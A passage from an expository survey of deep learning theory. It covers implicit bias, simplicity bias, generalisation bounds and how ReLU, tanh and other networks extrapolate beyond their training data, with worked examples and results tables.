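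However, convergence can be extremely slow. The gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps. Suppose we train the classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ from the first section further on two examples, (0.5, 0) with label +1 and (−0.5, 0) with label −1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Since $x_2$ is zero in both examples, its coefficient stays at 10, and the classifier approaches that direction only as the coefficient of $x_1$ grows. With steps of size 1, the coefficient of $x_1$ takes about 600 steps to reach 10 and about $2\times10^{22}$ to reach 100. Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that classifiers generalise well long before they converge, but that again concerns fresh draws, which in this example always have $x_2 = 0$.

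For deep networks the known result is weaker. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. The tent function of the first section is one, since doubling all its weights and biases quadruples its output. ReLU networks qualify if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first hidden layer. For these, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, analysed gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss ever becomes small enough, the direction of the complete list of weights $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of

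$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but here it need not be even a local optimum. The margin here measures the network's output relative to the size of its weights, not the distance from an image to the class boundary, so a large margin doesn't by itself protect against small changes to the image. Vardi adds that the implicit bias of networks with skip connections, such as the widely used ResNets, is not well understood, and that it is unclear whether the known margin bounds are tight enough to explain generalisation in practice.

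### What random weights compute

A rival explanation is that the architecture already favours simple functions, so almost any method of fitting the data would generalise. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones. For example, the network $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(ux)$ has one input and one hidden neuron. If $u$ and $v$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, five of the nine settings give the zero function, because $u$ or $v$ is zero, and the other four each give a different function. With a second hidden layer, $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(t\,\mathrm{relu}(ux))$, there are 27 settings, and 23 of them give the zero function.

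In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested for this effect by experiment. They gave small, untrained networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed. The networks had seven yes-or-no inputs, so there were $2^{128}$ possible functions. Simple functions came up vastly more often than complicated ones.

Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues then asked whether this matters for trained networks. They compared how often stochastic gradient descent arrives at a given function with how often randomly drawn weights produce it, counting only weights that fit the training data. The two frequencies broadly agreed. In 2025 they described the effect as a bias, resembling Occam's razor, towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function.

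This suggests that gradient descent could even be replaced by guessing, which means drawing all the weights at random until some fit the training data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that guessing generalised about as well as gradient descent. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein then found confounding factors in that comparison, and gradient descent did better in their own experiments, especially with wide networks.

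Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simplified problem in which they could prove what happens. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The learned matrix is a product $W_d\cdots W_2W_1$, so it resembles a network with $d$ layers. In their experiments the unknown was a 5×5 matrix of rank one, which means that every row was a multiple of a single row. Such a matrix has 25 entries but depends on only nine independent numbers. They used 15 measurements, which were too few to determine an arbitrary 5×5 matrix but could be enough for a learner that favoured low rank.

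As the layers widen, guessing gets worse until it is no better than ignoring the data. A very wide random product behaves like a matrix of independent random entries, so fitting the 15 measurements gives no information about anything else. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent succeeds at any width for a two-layer linear version, under suitable conditions. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which networks need gradient descent to generalise.

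Greater depth, by contrast, improves guessing. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so the guesses already have the right structure, and the probability of failure falls in proportion to $1/d$. This theorem assumes linear layers, a true matrix of rank one and a normalisation that the theorem about width doesn't use. The two results show that neither explanation can be right for every architecture, but they don't establish which is right for networks trained on photographs.

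### A small network inside a large one

In October 2026, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that guessing can generalise in deep ReLU networks. Their learner picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings within $[-M, M]$ that fit the training data, with no preference for simple ones. The large network has $D$ layers of $W$ neurons. The crucial assumption is that some smaller network, with $d$ layers of $w$ neurons, reproduces the true function almost exactly. Nobody needs to know what the smaller network is. With high probability, the large network's error rate on fresh draws is then at most about

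$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. An error here means an output that differs from the true value by more than a chosen tolerance $\tau$.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of all weight settings. Settings that imitate the small network take up a surprisingly large volume. In each layer, let $w$ of the $W$ neurons copy the small network, and keep the others switched off with negative biases. A switched-off neuron outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can have any value. Only the outgoing weights of the $w$ copying neurons and all the biases are restricted, roughly $wW$ of the $W^2$ numbers per layer. Each restricted number can still vary within a small interval covering $1/q$ of its range. The settings that imitate the small network therefore make up at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of all settings.

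Bad settings that fit the data are rare for a different reason. A network with an error rate of at least $t$ gets all $n$ training examples right with a probability of at most $(1-t)^n \le e^{-tn}$. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 examples, this probability is less than $10^{-45}$. On average, then, bad settings that happen to fit make up at most $e^{-tn}$ of all settings. Dividing one share by the other gives

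$$\Pr(\text{error rate} \ge t) \;\lesssim\; \frac{e^{-tn}}{q^{-wWD}} = e^{\,wWD\log q \,-\, tn},$$

which becomes tiny once $t$ exceeds $wWD\log q/n$ by a little. The factor $d$ in the rate comes from $\log q$. Small errors in the copied weights can grow exponentially through the $d$ layers of the small network, so the intervals have to be correspondingly narrow.

Unlike the capacity bounds, this bound depends on the labels. A small network may be able to fit the true labels, but random labels need a network large enough to memorise them, and the bound is then useless, as it should be. The bound also assumes that the inputs are bounded, independent draws from one distribution, and that all the labels are correct. Madhow and Wang can also allow $m$ corrupted labels, but the rate then becomes about $W(wD+m)d/n$. When a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, this leaves an error of the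 order of $W\epsilon$, which is already too large to guarantee anything with 1% wrong labels and layers of 100 neurons.

Even with perfect labels, the theorem requires too many examples to be practical yet. For a large network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, which has about nine million weights, and a small one with three layers of ten neurons, $wdWD$ is only 300,000. But for 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, $M = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem's logarithmic terms raise the requirement to about nine million examples, not counting a further constant. The result is informative about how the error scales and what kind of assumption suffices.

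This learner is impractical because the obvious way to run it is to draw weights until some fit the data, and the share that fit is usually far too small. Alexander and colleagues had to abandon this method with ReLU even for their five-by-five matrices, because it needed too many draws. Gradient descent does not sample uniformly, so the theorem doesn't directly cover networks trained with it. The theorem does show that good generalisation is possible without help from the optimiser when a small network explains the data. It is compatible with the failure of very wide networks in matrix recovery, since the bound grows with $W$ and eventually guarantees nothing.

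### Occam's razor in dispute

According to most of these accounts, many networks fit the data, the learner prefers the simple ones (those with a small norm, a smooth output or a short description), and simple ones generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step. The classical theorems prove that a simple class of functions, meaning one with low capacity, has a small gap between training and test error whatever the data are like. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of an individual function, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem. They think that using the word "simplicity" for both makes the newer accounts seem as well supported as the older ones.

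They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a short description in one language may need a long one in another. The number of parameters is no better guide, since the family $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one parameter but infinite capacity. Conversely, a class of a few very complicated functions has low capacity, so the classical guarantees apply to it in full.

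The most direct reply is that there is a theorem about description length. Fix a coding language before seeing the data, and let $|h|$ be the number of bits needed to describe the network $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network satisfies

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a network that fits them all and has a description of 10,000 bits makes at most 26% errors on fresh draws. Storing the small Inception's weights at 32 bits each takes 53 million bits, which makes the bound worthless, so the bound is useful only if the network is highly compressible. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, even given the photographs. A network that has memorised the labels can have no shorter description, so its bound is at least 1.07, which guarantees nothing because an error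 rate cannot exceed 1.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea by replacing the code with a probability distribution over networks, called the prior, which is chosen in advance. Wilson (2025) relies on these bounds in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that successful learning needs a flexible class of functions and a mild preference for simple ones, and that deep networks are not special in this respect. Linear models also show double descent, and he and Pavel Izmailov had earlier reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, a much older method. In his view, larger networks do better because their solutions can be more compressible than others that fit equally well.

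Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that some PAC-Bayes bounds give meaningful guarantees for real networks, but reply that such a bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, and that the bound doesn't explain why they should be. This seems right. The bound with $|h|$ works because there are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits by luck. An equally short list of complicated networks, fixed in advance, would have the same guarantee, but presumably none of them would fit. The theorem gives a guarantee if we find a short description that fits, but whether there is one depends on the data. Madhow and Wang's assumption of a small network has the same role.

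This leaves the question of why real data should have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues think "the world is simple" is too sweeping an answer to explain much. They take more seriously the possibility that people help to create simple patterns when they collect, sort and label data. Another approach is to look at one kind of data at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities, including correlations that follow power laws, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Damien Teney and colleagues trace the preference for simple functions to the ReLU. They conclude that the ReLU is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

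Even on images, the simplest adequate rule may not be the one a person would want. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner that minimises the bits needed to describe its rule plus the extra bits needed to correct the rule's predictions on $N$ examples. Suppose that a rule for recognising water birds by the water behind them takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per photograph to correct, while a rule based on their shape takes 7,000 bits to describe and needs no correction. The background rule then takes fewer bits in total until there are 20,000 photographs. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched from colour to shape as the model predicts. But more data can also favour a complicated rule that exploits details specific to the source of the pictures. Any of these rules may do well on new examples from the same source,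 so a bound on the error rate there does not show which rule a network has learned, or whether it would recognise a water bird standing on land.

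## From 2018: what networks output far from their training data

The bounds in the previous section apply to new samples from the training distribution, but a network also gives an output for inputs that this distribution never produces. Suppose the tent function of the first section, $f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, fits a set of examples that all lie between 0 and 2. The formula gives $f(3) = -1$ and $f(10) = -8$, though no example supports these values. They come from the last straight piece, which keeps its slope of −1 because no neuron has a corner beyond 1.

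Adding a third neuron, $c\,\mathrm{relu}(x-2)$, leaves the output at every training input unchanged but changes $f(10)$ to $-8 + 8c$, which can be any number. The output at 10 therefore depends on the architecture and the training procedure. Since 2018, researchers have worked out what these typically produce, but their results seem to conflict. Some found that networks become almost certain of their predictions as inputs move further from the training data, while others found that the outputs approach a constant, cautious prediction.

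### Confidence along a ray

The tent function becomes a two-class classifier if $f(x)$ is the logit of class A and the logit of class B is always zero.

| $x$ | $f(x)$ | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0.73 |
| 3 | −1 | B | 0.73 |
| 10 | −8 | B | 0.9997 |
| −10 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |

To the right of the examples, the classifier becomes more certain the further away the input is. Hein and colleagues proved that almost every ReLU classifier does this in almost every direction. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. In each affine region the logits are $Vx + a$, with one row of $V$ for each class. If no region has two identical rows, then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ for which

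$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

To prove this, they follow the ray from the origin through $x$. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in a single region, where the gap between two logits is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + a_k - a_l.$$

Here $v_k$ and $v_l$ are the rows of $V$ for the two classes. Unless $x$ is perpendicular to $v_k - v_l$, the gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax confidence approaches 1.

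The tent classifier does not meet the condition for inputs below 0. Both its neurons are inactive there and both logits stay at zero, so the confidence remains at 0.5 no matter how far the input is from 0. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine normal training producing such a region, and they know of no way to enforce one in every direction.

Dividing all logits by a constant is a common correction for overconfidence, but it only moves the effect farther from the training data. With a constant of 10, the tent classifier reaches a confidence of 0.9997 at $x = 82$ instead of $x = 10$.

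The logits of an RBF network all approach zero far from the training examples, so every class gets about the same probability there. Hein and colleagues derive a distance sufficient for this. Suppose there are ten classes, the kernels have width $\sigma$, and the coefficients of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Then at a distance of $2.7\sigma$ from the nearest example, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%.

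The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values can't exceed 1 and scaling an image up soon pushes them past that limit. Hein and colleagues took images of uniform noise and looked for the smallest scaling factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%. The theorem does not predict this, since clipping takes the image off the ray. Scaling by 28 and then clipping leaves about 96% of the pixel values at their maximum, so the SVHN networks were confidently classifying images that were almost plain white.

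### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried to correct the problem in training. They filled half of every batch with noise images, made by blurring random or shuffled pixels, and added a loss term that penalises the highest class probability on these images. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), applies adversarial training around noise instead of photographs. It searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, and applies the penalty there. The search takes 40 gradient steps and may change each pixel by up to 0.3.

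The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | With noise | With ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

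Neither method harmed accuracy on CIFAR-10. Test error was 8.87% with both ordinary training and noise training, and 8.44% with ACET. Both methods made the network much less confident about house numbers, which it had never seen, but not about CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like its training images. After training on plain noise, the network was still confident about some images close to each noise image, and only ACET's search removed this confidence.

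ACET lowered the confidence on adversarial photographs, although training had included none. But on CIFAR-10, confidence hardly helped to tell adversarial photographs from ordinary ones. A randomly chosen ordinary test photograph had higher confidence than a randomly chosen adversarial one in only 51% of cases. On house numbers the figure was 78%.

The theorem applies to the ACET networks too. On CIFAR-10, scaling noise by a median factor of 45.3 brought their confidence to 99.9%. On CIFAR-100, the factor was 9.9, the same as after ordinary training. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem entirely.

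### How soon the output becomes a straight line

The proof shows that each ray ends in a single region, but not how far out this happens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in practice ReLU networks become nearly linear almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs along directions from the origin. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

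They also proved how quickly this happens in networks with one hidden layer. Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output at another:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The gradients here are with respect to the weights $\theta$. In the first section, gradient descent adjusted a single weight $v$ in the network $\mathrm{relu}(x) + v\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$. The derivative of the output with respect to $v$ is $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, so $K(1.5, 1.5) = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and $K(10, 1.5) = 9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$. The step that lowered the output at 1.5 by 0.25 therefore lowered it at 10 by 4.5, eighteen times as much.

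$K$ normally changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights, but it stays fixed in an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random initial weights and infinitely small steps. Training with squared error then changes the output by a weighted sum of terms $K(x, x_i)$, one for each training example. The result is a kernel machine, a method that Bengio and colleagues had criticised in 2005, but the ReLU kernel does not fade with distance as a Gaussian kernel does.

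The result straightens out because the set of active neurons changes less and less as the input $tu$ moves farther along a direction $u$. A hidden neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is active if $t\,w\cdot u + b$ is positive. For large $t$, the bias matters only to neurons for which $|w\cdot u|$ is less than $|b|/t$, and their share shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Once the set of active neurons hardly changes, the kernel is almost exactly linear in $t$, and so is a sum of such kernels. Xu and colleagues' theorem gives a matching rate, in which the slope comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value at a distance proportional to $1/\epsilon$. In their experiments, deeper networks of ordinary width behaved the same way, although the theorem does not cover them.

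### When a straight line is the right answer

A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the true function is almost linear along directions from the origin. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate a quadratic function, a sum of cosines and a sum of square roots. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has kinks but is linear along every ray from the origin.

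A network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target is linear. Suppose the target is $y = x$ and every training input is positive. The network $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ fits all the examples but outputs 0 instead of $-3$ at $x = -3$. Xu and colleagues proved that a network in the infinitely wide setting learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In a special case with $d$ inputs, $d$ perpendicular examples and their negatives are enough. In experiments, errors outside the training range grew much larger when they held one coordinate of the training data constant or restricted coordinates to one sign. They suggest that spurious correlations, like the one between cows and grass in the first section, do harm in a similar way, because some combinations of features are missing from the training data.

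The architecture can also supply the nonlinear part of a function, so that the network only has to learn the linear part. For example, the shortest distance from a starting point to a town is the minimum, over all the town's neighbours, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. A graph neural network computes a value for each town by applying a small ReLU network to each neighbour and combining the results, usually by adding them. The small network then has to approximate the minimum, which it does reliably only for distances like those in training. If the designers replace the sum with a minimum, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear.

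Xu and colleagues tested this idea on finding shortest paths, finding the largest number of connections at any point in a graph, and predicting how bodies move under mutual forces. With a suitable architecture or choice of inputs, the networks predicted well on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths they had not seen. But someone has to know which nonlinearity to build in, or search through many candidates. Accuracy inside the training range is not enough to identify the right one, because an ordinary network may do equally well there.

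The activation function has a similar effect. Networks with the S-shaped function $\tanh$ extrapolated $\tanh$ well if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other functions. Two-layer networks that square their weighted sums extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a network with one input and $\tanh$ or sigmoid neurons approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. This happens because every neuron levels off. The result concerns the limit, so the output may still be changing well beyond the data. For example, a neuron that computes $\tanh(0.1x)$ has reached only 0.46 at $x = 5$.

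The shape of a single neuron's activation function can also be a poor guide to how a network behaves far from its training data. Rocha and colleagues found that a network using the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, diverged from the target on both sides of its training data, although the GELU itself is nearly zero on one side and nearly linear on the other. This is probably because some neurons in the network have positive input weights and others have negative ones, so some remain active in each direction.

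### Almost every test image is outside the hull

None of these results refers to the convex hull of the training inputs, which many accounts use to separate interpolation from extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues drew on a 1988 theorem about points chosen uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. In 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

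Data lying on a manifold of few dimensions doesn't help. Balestriero and colleagues drew points from a single bent line that runs through many dimensions in turn, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole line.

The researchers tested whether a trained network moves test images into the hull by giving them a better representation. They used ResNet-18, a network that turns an image into 512 numbers, after pretraining it on ImageNet. They compared test images with training images on a few of these numbers at a time. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

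| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

An image that is outside the hull on 30 of the numbers is also outside on all 512, so the true shares are at most those in the last column. Two-dimensional plots of such representations can easily mislead. The researchers applied eight popular plotting methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but many appeared among the others in the plots.

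Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models are always extrapolating and that this does no harm, but the first claim depends on how extrapolation is defined. Xu and colleagues define it as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. By that definition, a network that classifies a new ImageNet photograph is not extrapolating, even if the photograph is outside the convex hull of the training data.

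The second definition, the support, seems more useful for understanding errors, because nearly every photograph is outside the hull, whether the network gets it right or wrong. The hull test also doesn't measure how far outside a photograph is. Balestriero and colleagues partly accept this, since they present their results as a challenge to using the hull as a guide to performance. But the support is hard to apply, because nobody can list which photographs a distribution could produce.

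### Drifting back to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs moved towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input. They call this guess the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest average training loss. With cross-entropy and ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10% for each class. In contrast, the theorem of Hein and colleagues and the high confidence they measured on noise suggest that networks are overconfident about anything unfamiliar.

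They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unusual data, including corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, drawings of ImageNet objects, office objects in unfamiliar styles, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a small separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The better this classifier could tell them apart, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant. The trend was fairly consistent across image and text networks and three different losses.

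With one of the losses, a network predicts a number together with its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew on less familiar inputs, as expected if the network was approaching the best guess it could make without seeing the input. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs make every output smaller.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Each layer multiplies a representation by a weight matrix and adds biases. After training, the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those that the representations of training inputs occupy. Less of an unfamiliar input's representation lies in those directions, so the product is smaller, and the shrinkage compounds across layers. If each of four layers preserved 60% of the usual size, only 13% would be left. The output then depends mainly on the biases. When the researchers set the representation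 at a late layer to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the optimal constant.

They supported this with a theorem about deep ReLU networks without bias terms in the hidden layers. The implicit bias of gradient descent, described in the previous section, pushes the weight matrices of such networks towards rank one, so only one direction matters in each layer. If an input's representation has almost no component in that direction, the final output is small. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that this is true of unfamiliar inputs, but could not prove it. They also showed that the last layer's bias term is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the boundary. This term approximates the optimal constant if the classes occur in the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set.

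Whether the constant is a cautious answer depends on the loss. In one experiment, a network could name one of ten classes or abstain. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average, so a network trained to predict the rewards should abstain when it falls back on the constant. It did abstain more often on photographs of cars with more added noise. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. When it falls back on its constant, which is the list of class frequencies, it still names the most probable class.

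### When each result holds

Both results can be true of the same network, because Kang and colleagues' theorem covers inputs of length at most 1, while Hein and colleagues let the length grow without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. Suppose an unfamiliar input of length 1 gives two logits that differ by 0.02, for a confidence of 0.505. Multiplying the input by 400 raises the difference to 8 and the confidence to 0.9997. A bias in the last layer doesn't prevent this, because it stays the same size while the rest of the output grows.

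We should therefore expect the drift when networks are given unfamiliar photographs of ordinary brightness, and the rise in confidence when they are given inputs with values far outside the usual range. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014 was confident about Gaussian noise with values far outside that range.

The drift may also stop well short of the optimal constant, which for CIFAR-10 is a confidence of 10%. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on test photographs, between 74% and 80% on images from other collections, and 83% on noise. The researchers could also find an image near each noise image that raised the confidence to practically 100%. Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor guide to confidence on inputs that someone has searched for. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs among the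 exceptions to their rule, and say that they cannot yet characterise exactly when the drift occurs.

### A sine wave or a polynomial

All of this describes what networks tend to output. Whether that output is correct is a separate question, and the training data alone cannot answer it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, demonstrate this with two functions, $\sin x$ and the first five terms of its Taylor series:

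$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the two never differ by more than 0.007. At $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

The researchers trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 $\tanh$ neurons to predict $\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and tested it for $x$ between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They trained a second network of the same design with the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ as input instead of $x$. They also tested two large pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN makes predictions from tables, and TimesFM forecasts time series. The errors are percentages of the average size of the true values.

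| Model | Input | Error inside the interval | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | $x$ | – | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | – | 1.0% |

The two networks fitted the data equally well, so testing them inside the interval could not have shown which would succeed outside it. The second network's input, $(\sin x, \cos x)$, repeats every $2\pi$, so its training data already covered the test inputs.

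Even with plain $x$, TimesFM's forecast was within 9.5% of the sine, apparently because its pretraining biases it towards waves. It also continued the polynomial's values as a wave, missing the polynomial by 99.8%. A method that fits short formulas continued the polynomial with an error of 0.0%, but its error on the sine was more than 9,999%.

With perfectly exact measurements, one could tell these two functions apart inside the interval. Noise makes this much harder. Let $\varepsilon_W$ be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two candidate functions over the training interval, $n$ the number of measurements and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their noise. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing between the candidates, the probability of being right is, for at least one of the two, no more than

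$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This includes choosing by training loss or by performance on held-out data from the same interval. For the sine and the polynomial, $\varepsilon_W$ is about 0.0014. With noise of 0.1, a thousand measurements allow at most 59%, and 95% requires about 50,000.

A few measurements just outside the interval are far more informative. At $x = 4$ the two functions differ by 0.095, so twelve measurements there are enough to pick the right one 95% of the time. But this only decides between these two functions. Infinitely many others agree with the sine up to 4 and depart from it afterwards, like the tent function with its extra neuron.

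A neural network can extrapolate badly even when given suitable inputs. In a second experiment, the true function was $x^2$, with training data between 1 and 2 and tests between 2 and 10. On logarithmic scales this function is a straight line, $\log y = 2\log x$. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% beyond the training range, but a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. Unlike the circle, the logarithm doesn't bring new inputs back into the training range, so the model still has to continue the line correctly.

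Aguilar and colleagues found that well-chosen inputs also helped in chemistry, planetary orbits, gene detection across species, and microscope images from different hospitals. Each case required knowledge of the problem that the training examples did not contain. Rocha and colleagues make the same point about built-in symmetries and other successful repairs, which all depend on a designer supplying the right structure.

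They also argue that a model cannot identify which distant answers its training data determines unless it assumes a particular kind of rule. They tested this on a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. For a model that had recovered the exact rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions. Groups of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to the same questions, while methods that estimate uncertainty from distance to the training data rated those questions the most uncertain of all.

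### Which new inputs fail

If distance is a poor guide, one needs another way to judge how closely a new input is related to the training data. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, use the gradient kernel for this. They build on a formula that Pedro Domingos derived in 2020. For training with infinitely small steps up to time $T$,

$$f_T(x) - f_0(x) = \frac1N\int_0^T \Big(r_1(t)\,K_t(x_1,x) + \dots + r_N(t)\,K_t(x_N,x)\Big)\,dt.$$

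Here $f_t$ is the network at time $t$, $K_t$ is the kernel $K$ for its weights at that time, and $r_i(t)$ is the rate at which raising the output at example $i$ would lower the loss there. With squared error, $r_i(t)$ is twice the target minus the output. Each example's contribution depends on how wrong the network was about it at the time and how well its gradient aligned with the gradient at $x$. Unlike the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network, $K_t$ may change during training. Guo and colleagues extended the formula to the average output of networks trained on random batches, including with Adam and other widely used variants of gradient descent. The extended formula has an error that shrinks as the step size does.

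Two inputs count as similar here if training on one changes the output at the other. Similar inputs may be far apart in pixel space, and neighbouring inputs may be only weakly related, which helps to explain why hulls and distances predict so little. This also weakens the 2005 argument's contrast between deep networks and kernel machines, because a network can also combine stored examples by similarity, using a measure of similarity that it has partly learned.

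Guo and colleagues also proved that, with squared error, the error remaining when training ends lies close to the kernel's null space, which consists of the patterns of error that no small change in the weights can reduce. This nearly restates what it means for gradient descent to have stopped. The proof treats the loss as an average over the whole training distribution, so it leaves out the effect of having only finitely many examples. It also requires smooth networks, which excludes ReLU, and covers only inputs from the training distribution.

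The same reasoning gives a more informal criterion for inputs from outside the training distribution. Training moves the weights along the gradients of the training examples, so an input whose gradient is perpendicular to all of these keeps, to a first approximation, the output it had before training. In the single-weight network of the first section, for example, training inputs between 0 and 1 have no effect on the output at 1.5 because the kernel between them and 1.5 is zero. In simple numerical experiments, Guo and colleagues found that extrapolation failed where new inputs added directions to the space spanned by the gradients.

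However, checking only whether a new gradient adds a direction will not work for large networks. The small Inception network of the previous section had 1.6 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images with ten outputs each, so there are at most 500,000 gradients. These cannot span all the directions in which the weights can move, so almost any new photograph will add at least one more, even if the network classifies it correctly. The test would have the same weakness as the convex hull. A useful version would need to measure how much of the new gradient lies outside the span and how much that part affects the network's answer.

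## From 2018: high-dimensional geometry and the size of class regions

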